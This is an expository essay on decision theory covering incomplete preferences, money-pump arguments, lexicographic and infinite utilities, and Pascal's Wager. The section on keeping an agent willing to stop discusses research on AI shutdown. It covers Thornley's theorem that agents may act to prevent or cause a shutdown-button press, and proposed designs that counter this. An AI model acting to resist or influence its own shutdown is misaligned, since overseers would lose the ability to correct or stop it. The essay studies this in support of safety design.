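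An agent that follows Negative Dominance would lose the reason for excluding B in the table of choice rules, because it would not prefer a coin toss between A and C to B. Its preferences would also depend on how it groups its choices. The consumer may not prefer one coin toss between the fruit trades to doing nothing. But two independent tosses have a 50% chance of gaining two apples and two oranges, an outcome the consumer prefers to doing nothing, so Negative Dominance no longer rules out a preference for the pair. A consumer who values both fruits linearly could then accept two tosses as a package while seeing no reason to take either alone. Thoma raised the same difficulty for agents with a risk function. A multi-utility agent avoids this difficulty here, because the average gain is positive on each of its utility functions for one toss or two.

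## Incomplete preferences in a sequence of choices

An agent that cannot compare two options may choose either of them, but two such choices in a row can leave it worse off. Suppose someone is offered an army career, A, and can swap it for a career in the priesthood, B. They can then swap B for A⁻, the same army career with a salary $1,000 lower. They prefer A to A⁻ but cannot compare B with either. Each swap seems permissible, yet someone who makes both ends up with A⁻ when they could have kept A.

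Someone indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap, but a preferential gap offers no such protection.

The agent can incur the loss in this pump but isn't forced to. If it makes only the first swap, the person offering the trades has just given up B for A, so the pump is an unreliable way to exploit anyone. But an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference will make both swaps a quarter of the time.

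### Gustafsson's case for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to turn this permitted loss into a forced one. He assumes that an agent that makes both swaps, knowing what is on offer, has violated a requirement of rationality. If its beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the agent can no longer have A, and it has no preference between B and A⁻, so it must be the first. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later. Swapping A for B is therefore irrational even if the agent then keeps B, and it should keep A as a precaution.

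An agent that takes this precaution escapes the simple pump, but an exploiter can use its caution against it. In the following pump, each minus sign stands for a loss of $1,000 a year, and the agent keeps A if it refuses all four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | It keeps A |

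Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that at offer 4 it might choose either A or B⁻, which it cannot compare. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B, so it must accept B. At offer 2 it would be choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A⁻⁻, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A⁻. The agent must now accept offer 1 and lose $1,000 a year, although it could have kept its original salary by refusing every offer.

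The money pump works only if the agent still cannot compare the two options after either one is made slightly worse, so that it can compare neither A with B⁻ nor B with A⁻. Gustafsson thinks that whatever makes two options hard to compare should still do so whichever one is made worse, which seems reasonable for the two careers.

The precaution is easier to doubt. Suppose the agent always keeps what it has when it can't decide, and knows that it does. It can then refuse all four offers, confident that it will keep A. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. He thinks the objection is tempting only because it seems irrational for the agent to break its habit, which would mean that options it has already lost still matter. But the objection doesn't require that claim. If the agent has good reason to expect that it will keep A but then takes B⁻,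 its prediction was mistaken, but it needn't have been irrational to rely on it. Anyone who objects this way must deny Gustafsson's assumption that an agent that loses like this has violated a requirement of rationality.

Gustafsson also answers the complaint that completeness requires a finite mind to have infinitely many preferences. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if the agent compares them. A calculator stores a procedure for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and an agent could likewise use a compact procedure to rank options without storing infinitely many rankings. But the agent's preferences are still incomplete if the procedure sometimes ends without a ranking, as it may when the options are the army and the priesthood.

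### How the other axioms depend on completeness

Gustafsson's defence of the remaining axioms relies on his case for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. These preferences violate transitivity, but the dean's pump doesn't work on this agent, because the agent doesn't prefer C to A and so need not swap A for C. Gustafsson excludes such preferences by appealing to completeness. His arguments for independence and continuity rely on both completeness and transitivity.

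If the case for completeness fails, money pumps can still establish a weaker version of transitivity, which Gustafsson calls strong acyclicity. It requires that if an agent finds X₁ at least as good as X₂, X₂ at least as good as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, then it must not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. Small payments turn any violation into a cycle of strict preferences. For example, if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it should prefer X to Y minus a dollar. An exploiter can then pump the agent as the dean pumped the professor. The argument doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of options, so it also applies to agents with incomplete preferences.

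### Trading only for something better

Many writers on AI have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, which lead to something worse, by the agent's own standards, than another available strategy. They expected advanced artificial agents to notice this and become expected utility maximizers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that non-maximizers will pursue dominated strategies. A representation theorem describes agents that obey the axioms and doesn't show that other agents lose anything. Money pump arguments try to show that they do, but these arguments need further assumptions about how agents choose over time, and an agent with incomplete preferences may be able to reject those assumptions.

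The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. In the original example, it would keep A because it does not prefer B to A. We can think of this agent as a committee with one member for each of its utility functions, where any member can veto a trade.

Under this rule, an agent that starts with A keeps A and an agent that starts with B keeps B, so an agent's choice depends on its history as well as its options. The economist Michael Mandler defended history-dependent choice in the 2000s. He distinguished preferences as judgments about what is better from preferences as dispositions to choose. An agent's judgments may be transitive but incomplete, while its choices are complete but intransitive. For instance, it might swap A for B on one occasion and B for A⁻ on another, without judging A⁻ to be as good as A.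 It avoids harm if it takes account of what it had before and so never makes the two swaps in succession.

Wentworth's rule protects an agent from losses, but it can make the agent miss a gain when the second offer improves on its starting option. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A⁺, the army career with a higher salary. The agent refuses the first swap because it does not prefer B to A, so it ends up with A when it could have had A⁺.

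Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that an agent in this position has a reason to complete its preferences. In a simplified version of their example, John and David share a pizza and can each veto any trade. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. There is a 20% chance that they start with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and an 80% chance that they start with anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. John vetoes the trade for anchovy and David vetoes the trade for pepperoni, so they always keep the topping they start with.

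Before John and David know which pizza they will start with, they could agree that John will give up his veto and David will give up his with probability 1/4. They would then switch from mushroom to anchovy in 20% of cases and from anchovy to pepperoni in 80% × 1/4 = 20% of cases. The chance of anchovy stays at 80%, but the 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. If their incomplete preferences leave such a bargain open, they can do better by making it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that once no such bargain remains, the pair's trades fit a single utility function.

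Thornley replied that the bargain helps because John and David look ahead when they make it but consider only the next pizza when they trade. The designer of a short-sighted agent may therefore have a reason to complete its preferences in advance, but an agent that looks ahead while trading can get the same benefit without completing them.

### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley's own rule lets an agent choose freely between options it cannot compare, as long as the choice doesn't leave it with something worse than an option it turned down earlier or could still reach. The table shows which options an agent can end up with under three rules if it starts with A, can swap A for B, and can then swap B for a third option.

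| Rule | If the third option is A⁻ | If the third option is A⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely at every gap | A, B or A⁻ | A, B or A⁺ |
| Trade only for something preferred (Wentworth) | A | A |
| Avoid anything worse than an option turned down or still available (Thornley) | A or B | B or A⁺ |

Only Thornley's rule excludes the inferior outcome in both cases. If the third option is A⁻, an agent that has swapped A for B must keep B. If it is A⁺, the agent must swap A for B, but may then keep B.

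Wentworth objects that an agent rarely knows which trades it will be able to make. Thornley answers that the agent can predict its own later choices and treat each present option as a lottery. Suppose that after swapping A for B, the agent has an even chance of being offered A⁺, and would accept the offer with probability p. Swapping then gives it a p/2 chance of ending up with A⁺, and otherwise it keeps B. The agent should swap if it prefers this lottery to A, but may keep A if it has no preference between them.

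Thornley seems right to reject the principle that makes keeping A look like a mistake. According to that principle, the agent should swap because swapping leads to either A⁺ or B, and it doesn't prefer A to either. The same principle led to a preference cycle in the example with three tickets. It would also require someone to give up the army for the priesthood because of a one-in-a-million chance of getting back into the army with an extra dollar.

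An agent may also miss A⁺ because it doesn't know that a later trade exists, much as someone misses a prize by not buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket. The agent ends up worse off than it could have been, but this doesn't show that its preferences are at fault, since an agent with complete preferences can miss opportunities for the same reason.

### Petersen's rule for whole plans

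Sami Petersen has developed a similar idea into a formal rule. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it. An agent with both properties is invulnerable, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. The agent may follow a plan if it satisfies two conditions:

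- The plan is strongly maximal, a condition that Petersen takes from Richard Bradley. The agent rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan, then every plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out, and repeats this until it can exclude nothing more.
- No plan that was available earlier was better.

Strong maximality is stricter than ordinary maximality when preferences are not transitive. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, but cannot compare A with C. Ordinary maximality permits C because the agent prefers nothing to it. Strong maximality excludes C because it is only as good as B, which is worse than A. Petersen's main results don't require transitivity. They require only strong acyclicity, which money-pump arguments support without assuming completeness.

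The rule defeats Gustafsson's four-offer pump. At the start, the agent can plan to end up with A, A⁻, A⁻⁻, B or B⁻, and only A and B are permissible. If it plans to keep A, it refuses every offer. If it plans to get B, it refuses the first two offers and accepts the third. The rule forbids it to take B⁻ at offer 4, because it could have had B. The agent therefore has no reason to pay to avoid ending up with B⁻.

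Petersen's results cover the three approaches to choosing over time, for agents that face a finite number of plans. Suppose first that the agent knows which choices it will face and has no uncertainty about the outcomes. Even a myopic agent is then unexploitable if it uses strong maximality. To be opportunistic as well, an agent has to plan ahead and apply the full rule. A naive agent that does so considers a plan permissible later if and only if it considers it permissible now, so it never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

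Petersen proves the same consistency for naive agents under uncertainty, given three further conditions. The agent's preferences between plans must not change over time. It must value a plan by averaging over the situations in which it might have to act. The probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This last condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's plans and uses the prediction to decide what to offer it.

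A sophisticated agent doesn't need the last condition, but it has to decide what to predict when it might later choose either of two options. Petersen uses a method from Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent divides its problem into one version for each choice it might make, solves each version, and compares the solutions. This method guarantees opportunism with the full rule, but not with strong maximality alone. A resolute agent carries out the plan it chose at the start, so this case needs no separate proof. Petersen assumes precise probabilities, so his proofs do not cover agents that represent their beliefs with a set of probability functions.

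Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind, so these proofs don't refute him. He accepts that a requirement to follow a plan unless one prefers to deviate from it would block his argument for completeness, but he doesn't think rationality requires this. An agent at offer 4 avoided planning for B⁻ only because B was better, and B is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in taking B⁻.

Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require the agent to stick to its plan, but the agent can still choose to do so. It doesn't prefer B⁻ to A, so it can refuse B⁻ without going against its current preferences. In the Allais draw, by contrast, a resolute agent with a risk function has to turn down a gamble that it now prefers. Resolute choice is therefore much easier to defend for an agent with incomplete preferences than for one that violates independence. If the agent can also predict that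 it will stick to its plan, it doesn't need to pay anyone to stop it from abandoning the plan.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

An agent that follows these rules must sometimes choose one option over another even though it cannot compare the two. After turning down A, for instance, it must choose B over A⁻. Critics therefore suspect that after enough choices, the agent will act as if its preferences were complete. The incompleteness would then exist only in the designer's description of the agent. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

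Petersen's answer is to distinguish what an agent may choose from what it does choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule stands between a bale of hay and a bucket of water and cannot compare them. Once it walks towards the water, we can predict that it will drink, but this doesn't show that it prefers water, because it could have gone to the hay. Similarly, an agent that knows its possible future choices can settle on any permissible plan at the start. It may then look as if it is acting on a preference, even though other plans were equally permissible.

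One sequence of choices is not enough to distinguish an agent with incomplete preferences from an expected utility maximizer, since some utility function will usually fit whatever the agent did. We need to know what it would choose from different menus. Suppose it may take either A⁺ or B from the menu A, A⁺, B. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between A⁺ and B. It would then prefer B⁺ to A⁺ and always take B⁺ from the menu A⁺, B, B⁺, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences may still take A⁺.

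The concern is more serious when an agent discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it chooses B over A and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A⁻. If it extends Petersen's rule to every option it could have had, it must keep B, as if it preferred B to A⁻, even though it would have been free to take A⁻ if it had never turned down A.

Petersen proves limits on how often this can happen when there are no chance events. If the agent discovers new sequences of choices but no new outcomes, its free choices remain free. If it discovers new outcomes, the result depends on how its preferences divide them. Suppose it can compare any two army careers and any two careers in the priesthood, but never an army career with one in the priesthood. The best army career and the best career in the priesthood can't be worse than anything it turned down, so whenever both are available, it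 may choose either. In general, if the outcomes form n groups of mutually comparable outcomes, the agent's choice stays free between at least n outcomes. Petersen doesn't prove this for agents that face both chance events and unforeseen options, and his answer for agents that know their possible choices is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

The bound also assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many preferential gaps violate this assumption. For example, someone may be able to compare the priesthood with a much better-paid army career, and that career with an ordinary army career, but not the priesthood with the ordinary army career. Petersen's bound therefore applies only to gaps that no improvement can close, which excludes many of the most familiar ones.

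In a different objection, Wentworth doubts that it matters how many plans were permissible at the start if the agent then commits to one and acts on it consistently. Such a commitment seems harmless for a person choosing a career, who only needs to avoid a loss. It matters more if someone has given the agent preferential gaps to control its later behavior.

### Gaps as a way to keep an agent willing to stop

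Thornley wants to use gaps in this way. He considers artificial agents that can influence whether someone presses a button to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains a theorem that Thornley proved about such agents in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from its later choices, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press to what it expects with it, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

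Thornley proposes avoiding both results by giving the agent no preference between a longer life and a shorter one. It can still prefer one way of spending a life to another of the same length, so it has something to work towards. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent indifferent between a long life and a short one would prefer a slightly better version of either to the other, and would then have a reason to influence the button. An agent with a preferential gap, which still has no preference after such a small improvement, should be unwilling to give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely, though Thornley needs further conditions on how it ranks lotteries to guarantee this.

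The rules for sequences of choices matter here because a designer wants this agent to be competent as well as willing to stop. If gaps in its preferences led to dominated strategies, a competent agent might get rid of them. Petersen's results suggest that it needn't do so to avoid a loss, but they don't show that it would try to keep its gaps. Thornley himself has pointed out that an agent usually resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to make choices it now considers worse. If this agent turns a gap into a preference for a longer life, it will choose longer lives, which it doesn't now consider worse than shorter ones, so it seems to have no reason to object to the change. Thornley has called this a serious limitation, and one remedy he has considered is to train the agent to value keeping its pattern of preferences.

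A critic of Petersen's rule also worried that looking ahead could give the agent a reason to influence the button. In the career example, an agent that starts with A and foresees A⁺ must first swap A for B, although it cannot compare the two. If nobody presses the button in A and A⁺ but somebody does in B, the agent may have to move towards B to avoid settling for A. Petersen replies that the agent is still free to end up with either B or A⁺, and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements on how it chooses. He had not yet worked out how to combine his rule with those requirements.

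Thorstad questions whether designs of this kind are worthwhile, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by reducing the agent's performance. He also thinks that existing arguments, including Thornley's theorem, need substantial further assumptions to show that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. As an example of an alternative, he describes his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked it to drop the thing. An artificial agent with preferences like this might work towards its goals until someone asked it to stop, without needing a preferential gap between longer and shorter lives. On Thorstad's view, whether designers should accept the loss of performance depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist being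 shut down and why.

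## Agents who rank some goods infinitely above others

Suppose a patient is choosing a hospital for an operation. She wants to survive and be comfortable, but she wouldn't accept the slightest reduction in her chance of survival for any amount of comfort. She can compare every pair of options, but she violates continuity, like the traveller who would never risk the village for a chance of Paris. No lottery between surviving in comfort and dying is exactly as good to her as surviving in discomfort for sure. If the lottery carries any risk of death, she rejects it, and if it carries none, she prefers it because it guarantees comfort as well.

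An agent who ranks some goods infinitely above others isn't obviously making a mistake. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who prefers green socks to red ones but wouldn't give up even a tiny chance of immortality to get them. Continuity rules out this person's preference for green socks, which seems too harsh. Money pumps don't settle the matter either, since Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity doesn't quite give a real money pump.

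### Utilities in order of priority

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that such an agent still maximizes a kind of expected utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states his theorem for the case in which only continuity is dropped. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a list of utility functions u₁, u₂, …, u_d such that the agent ranks each lottery L by the list

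(EU₁(L), EU₂(L), …, EU_d(L))

Under lexicographic utility, the agent compares two lists of utilities by the first entry in which they differ, as we order words in a dictionary. If the agent's preferences also satisfy continuity, a single utility function is enough to represent them.

For the patient, u₁ is 1 if she survives and 0 if she dies, and u₂ measures her comfort from 0 to 100. Surviving in discomfort is worth (1, 0), and a lottery that gives survival in full comfort with probability p and death otherwise is worth (p, 100p). The lottery is worse than (1, 0) whenever p is below 1, because its first entry is smaller, and better when p is 1, because it is then worth (1, 100). So no value of p makes the two equally good.

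The first function, u₁, is unique except for the choice of scale, like an ordinary utility function. The second, u₂, is less definite, because we could add 50 × u₁ to it without changing any of the patient's preferences. She consults u₂ only when two lotteries have the same expected u₁, and the addition would then change the expected u₂ of both by the same amount. We therefore can't infer from her preferences how much better surviving is than dying on the scale of comfort.

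### When the lower good stops counting

Suppose hospital A offers a survival probability of 0.900000001 with no comfort, and hospital B offers 0.9 with full comfort. A is worth (0.900000001, 0) and B is worth (0.9, 90), so the patient must choose A, even if B becomes a million times more comfortable. If a billion patients made this choice, one more would survive on average, and the other 900 million survivors would give up all their comfort.

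The patient uses her second utility function only when two hospitals are equally safe, which almost never happens. Almost everything about a hospital has some effect on survival, including the length of the drive, the number of visitors and the softness of the mattress. If her estimates of survival can fall anywhere within a range, the chance that two of them are exactly equal is zero. She will therefore almost always choose as if she cared only about survival, even though her second utility function correctly describes what she would do in a tie.

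*VNM expected utility theory* reaches a similar conclusion. An agent should use its secondary utility only when it knows that it can't tell the options apart on the primary one, and otherwise it should keep thinking. In the essay's example, someone is bidding on socks in two online auctions that end at the same moment. If time runs out before they have worked out which colour gives them a better chance of immortality, they may choose the colour they like. But a bidder who runs out of time without finding a tie may still think one colour very slightly more likely to help, and lexicographic utility then requires them to choose it. An agent with little time is especially badly off, because calculating the next decimal place could always reverse its choice.

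### Thresholds, rounding and finite ratios

The patient could ignore differences in survival below some threshold, such as 0.1 percentage points, and let comfort decide.

| Hospital | Chance of survival | Expected comfort |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90.00% | 30 |
| Y | 89.94% | 40 |
| Z | 89.88% | 50 |

X and Y differ by only 0.06 points, so she prefers Y, which is more comfortable. For the same reason she prefers Z to Y. But X and Z differ by 0.12 points, so she prefers X to Z. Her preferences form a cycle, so the dean's money pump would work on her.

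She could instead set a target, so that comfort decides between any two hospitals with a survival chance of at least 90%. This avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose the first hospital offers a 95% chance of survival with little comfort, and the second offers a 90% chance with more. She chooses the second. But if a coin toss determines whether the surgeon arrives in time, and she dies on tails at either hospital, her chances fall to 47.5% and 45%. Both are below the target, so she switches to the first. She would also give up five percentage points of survival for more comfort, so she no longer ranks survival infinitely above comfort.

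The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. But the patient's chance of dying is about 10% at both hospital A and hospital B, which is too large to treat as zero. The proposal helps only if we single out the one-in-a-billion event in which A would save her and B would not, so her choice depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day has about a 63% chance of dying from it within 10,000 days.

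The patient's beliefs may not be precise enough to distinguish 0.900000001 from 0.9. If she rounds every survival chance to the nearest 0.1%, her preferences don't form a cycle, but the rounding creates arbitrary boundaries. Both 90.08% and 90.12% round to 90.1%, so she treats them as equal and lets comfort decide. If the coin toss halves both chances, they become 45.04% and 45.06%, which round to 45.0% and 45.1%. She must now give up any amount of comfort for a difference of 0.02 points, so rounding violates independence too.

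A set of probability functions represents vague beliefs better, but it doesn't produce ties. If A is safer according to some functions in the set and B is safer according to others, the patient has a preferential gap between them. Unlike a tie, a gap doesn't make comfort the deciding factor. If she adopts a rule that it does, her preferences can form a cycle again, because X and Y may be too close to rank for safety, and so may Y and Z, while X is clearly safer than Z.

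*VNM expected utility theory* suggests keeping the standard axioms but applying them only to preferences that are strong in a given context. When immortality is at stake, indifference between two pairs of socks means only that the agent wouldn't sacrifice any chance of immortality to get the pair they prefer. When only socks are at stake, the agent uses a different utility function. This is a reasonable way to leave minor concerns out of a calculation. But someone has to decide which context applies, and the patient faces a single choice that affects both comfort and survival.

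The remaining option is to make survival very important but not infinitely so. Suppose the patient maximizes 1,000,000 × u₁ + u₂. She would accept a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 for full comfort, and she chooses hospital B, which is worth 900,090, over A, which is worth 900,000.001. She satisfies all four axioms but gives up strict priority, because if comfort could increase without limit, enough of it would outweigh her life.

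Most people seem best described as valuing their lives at a large but finite multiple of small goods, since they will cross a street for $10 despite the slight risk of being killed. No finite number of choices could prove that the ratio is infinite instead, because a large enough finite ratio would always lead to the same choices. A lexicographic agent would act differently from them only if the stakes or the probabilities became more extreme.

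### Why an ordinary infinity fails

It might seem simpler to keep a single utility function and let it take the value infinity. Blaise Pascal did something like this in the seventeenth century, when he argued that we should try to believe in God because the reward would be infinite. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out the argument in modern terms. If God exists with probability q, and f is the finite utility of having wagered for God when there is no God, then

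EU(wager for God) = q × ∞ + (1 − q)f = ∞

Wagering against God has a finite expected utility, so a rational person must wager for God, however small q is.

Pascal's argument relies on the rule that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) shows that this rule undermines the argument. Suppose someone wagers for God only if a coin lands heads. The expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinity, so a coin toss for the infinite prize is worth as much as the prize itself. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Hájek adds that someone who has a beer instead, or practises devil worship, should assign some positive probability to wagering for God in the end. Every act then has infinite expected utility, and the theory can't recommend one over another.

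Hausner's approach gives up only continuity, but Bartha, following Edward McClennen, shows that adding infinity to the real numbers violates independence as well. An even chance of the infinite prize or a utility of 0 is worth the same as an even chance of the infinite prize or a utility of 1, although 1 is better than 0. The agent is also indifferent between a 99% chance and a 1% chance of the prize.

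Infinite losses cause a further difficulty. Some of Pascal's critics suggested that anyone who wagers against an existing God faces infinite punishment. A coin toss between wagering for and against God then has an expected utility containing infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We can't define this as zero, because adding a finite bonus to the reward would still give infinity minus infinity.

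George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when two acts offer the same prize, the agent should break the tie by choosing the act more likely to yield it. This rule gives the right answer for the coin toss, but Bartha objects that it is ad hoc unless it is part of a general account of the agent's preferences.

### Infinite numbers that behave like ordinary ones

Hájek sets two requirements for a better version of Pascal's Wager. The infinite prize must outweigh every finite consideration, and a smaller chance of it must have a smaller expected utility. Number systems that contain many infinite numbers meet both requirements. Two examples are the hyperreal numbers, which come from Abraham Robinson's work in the 1960s, and the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in 1976. In Conway's system, ω is greater than every real number but obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is less than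 ω and ω + 1 is greater. Heinz Skala and Howard Sobel proposed hyperreal utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Hájek, and more recently Chen and Rubio, among those who have considered surreal utilities.

The table compares three ways of valuing some infinite gambles. The last column gives the lexicographic value, a pair whose first entry is the chance of the infinite prize minus the chance of an infinite loss, and whose second entry is the expected finite utility.

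| Gamble | Ordinary infinity | Surreal | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for sure | ∞ | ω | (1, 0) |
| The prize and 1 extra unit | ∞ | ω + 1 | (1, 1) |
| A 1/2 chance of the prize | ∞ | ω/2 | (0.5, 0) |
| A one-in-a-million chance of the prize | ∞ | ω/1,000,000 | (0.000001, 0) |
| An even chance of the prize or an equal loss | Undefined | 0 | (0, 0) |
| A million units for sure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | (0, 1,000,000) |

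The values in the surreal column put all six gambles in order, and wagering for God outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to. Surreal values can also rank wagers on different gods, a case raised as an objection to Pascal since Diderot. If two gods offer the same prize and exist with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, wagering for the first is worth about 0.02ω and wagering for the second about 0.01ω, whereas with an ordinary infinity the two wagers would tie.

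The last two columns rank the gambles identically. A surreal number of the form aω + b is ranked like the pair (a, b), because any difference in a outweighs any difference in b. So surreal utilities don't help the patient choosing a hospital. If survival is worth ω, hospital A is worth 0.900000001ω and B is worth 0.9ω + 90, so she must still choose A.

Infinite numbers do add something if probabilities can be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. For example, a 1/ω chance of the infinite prize is worth (1/ω) × ω = 1, so an agent could be indifferent between this chance and one ordinary unit for sure. This restores a version of continuity, which fails when probabilities must be real numbers. Herzberg's *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011) proves a hyperreal counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The first of Hájek's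 requirements therefore assumes that the probability of the infinite prize isn't infinitesimal, since an infinitesimal chance of the prize may be worth only a finite amount.

### Why ω and not ω + 1?

Hájek has a further objection to his own proposals. Pascal thought that nothing could be better than salvation, and that adding one to infinity leaves it unchanged. But if salvation is worth ω, something else could be worth ω + 1, 2ω or ω². The lexicographic version has the same problem, since there seems to be no reason to stop at two levels of value. Hájek concludes that Pascal's defenders face a dilemma. If salvation can't be improved by adding to it, and lowering its probability doesn't reduce its expected value, every act ties. If lowering its probability does reduce its expected value, as in the new number systems, salvation can also be improved and is no longer the best possible thing.

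One answer is that bigger numbers may exist even if no outcome is valuable enough to be assigned them. Bartha agrees with Hájek that this doesn't capture what Pascal meant. But an agent that isn't trying to be faithful to Pascal can ask whether the choice of number affects its decisions. With ordinary probabilities and only one infinite prize, it doesn't. If we replace ω with ω + 1, 2ω or ω², the agent ranks every lottery over this prize and the finite outcomes as before.

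With two infinite prizes, it matters which utilities we assign, but the agent's preferences can help determine them. If the agent is indifferent between the first prize for sure and a 1/2 chance of the second, we can assign them utilities ω and 2ω. If it prefers any positive chance of the second prize to the first for sure, the second has to be infinitely more valuable, with a utility like ω². Infinitesimal probabilities make the choice of utility matter even with a single prize. A 1/ω chance of the prize is worth 1 if the prize is worth ω, but ω if the prize is worth ω². An agent that uses such probabilities therefore has to justify its choice of utility by its preferences over lotteries that contain them, and it's hard to see how it could have reliable preferences of this kind.

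### Relative utility

Bartha's own solution requires no new numbers except ordinary infinity. Instead of giving each option a utility, he compares two options, A and B, relative to a third option, Z, that is worse than both. When all three have finite utilities, the relative utility of A to B is

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)]

If A is infinitely valuable and B and Z are not, A's relative utility is ∞. The relative utility of a lottery is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

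Let S be salvation, B a pleasant life without it, and Z a miserable life. Compared with B, both S and a coin toss between S and Z have infinite relative utility, as Pascal's critics would expect. But compared with S, S has a relative utility of 1 and Z has 0, so the coin toss has ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the agent should prefer certain salvation to the toss.

This is how Bartha hopes to escape Hájek's dilemma. Salvation is worth ∞ relative to anything finite, and adding to ∞ makes no difference. The agent can still distinguish between different chances of salvation by comparing each with salvation itself. However, no single number gives the value of an option, so the agent has to choose a suitable comparison for each decision.

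Bartha proves a representation theorem for relative utility from the standard axioms without continuity. Hausner makes the same assumptions, so the two theories describe the same kind of agent in different ways. Relative utility may be a more natural description for someone who finds ω mysterious, but comfort matters no more to the patient under this description than under Hausner's.

### Options with no fair price

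More recent theorems cover a wider range of preferences. In *When No Price Is Right*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2022) start from an agent's willingness to trade and study what happens when some options have no fair price. This can happen when an option is worth more than any finite amount, like Pascal's prize, or when one option is better than another by less than any positive amount. For example, a bet may pay $1 if a perfectly random pointer stops at one exact point. Someone may prefer getting the bet for free to getting nothing, since it can only help them, yet refuse to pay any positive price for it.

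Schervish and colleagues represent these preferences with nonstandard numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal ones. This approach is more general than the lexicographic one. Nonstandard utilities can represent every preference that lists of ordinary probability functions can, and they cite Joseph Halpern's examples of preferences that such lists cannot represent. Schervish and colleagues also allow the value of a prize to depend on the state of the world, as the value of foreign currency depends on the exchange rate. The agent never has to calculate with nonstandard numbers, because its trades involve only ordinary ones. The theorist introduces the nonstandard numbers afterwards to describe what the agent has done.

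Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, show more exactly which numbers an agent needs. They assume that the agent's preferences are coherent, roughly meaning that no finite combination of trades it accepts guarantees a loss. They prove that any coherent preferences, even ones that leave some options unranked, can be extended to complete preferences that are still coherent. Complete, coherent preferences can be represented by expected utilities in some number system that includes the real numbers and keeps their usual order and arithmetic.

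The number system can consist of formal power series, which are sums such as 3ε⁻¹ + 5 + 2ε, where ε is infinitesimal, so the three terms are infinite, ordinary and infinitesimal. We compare two sums by their coefficients at the lowest power of ε where they differ, just as we compare lists of lexicographic utilities. Unlike lists, the sums can also be multiplied together. Pedersen and Alexander prove that, among systems that can't be enlarged without adding new orders of magnitude, theirs is the smallest that can contain the agent's preferences. This partly answers Hájek's question about where to stop, because the agent's preferences determine how many levels of value the system needs. No representation theorem can establish whether the agent is right to place one good a whole level above another.

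An agent can also lack both completeness and continuity. Suppose another patient ranks her sight and her hearing infinitely above comfort, but can't say which of the two matters more. We can represent her preferences by two lists of utilities, one in the order sight, hearing, comfort and the other in the order hearing, sight, comfort. She prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher on both lists. If one treatment is slightly safer for her sight and another is slightly safer for her hearing, she has a preferential gap between them, and making either treatment more comfortable won't give her a preference, however large the improvement.

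Some preferences that violate both axioms have no such representation, even with finitely many outcomes, but mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which one exists. Schervish and colleagues show more generally that an incomplete preference of the kind they study is equivalent to the consensus of a group of complete ones. A single nonstandard utility function can agree with all of the agent's preferences, but it will also rank options the agent leaves unranked.

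### A robot that must obey a shutdown instruction

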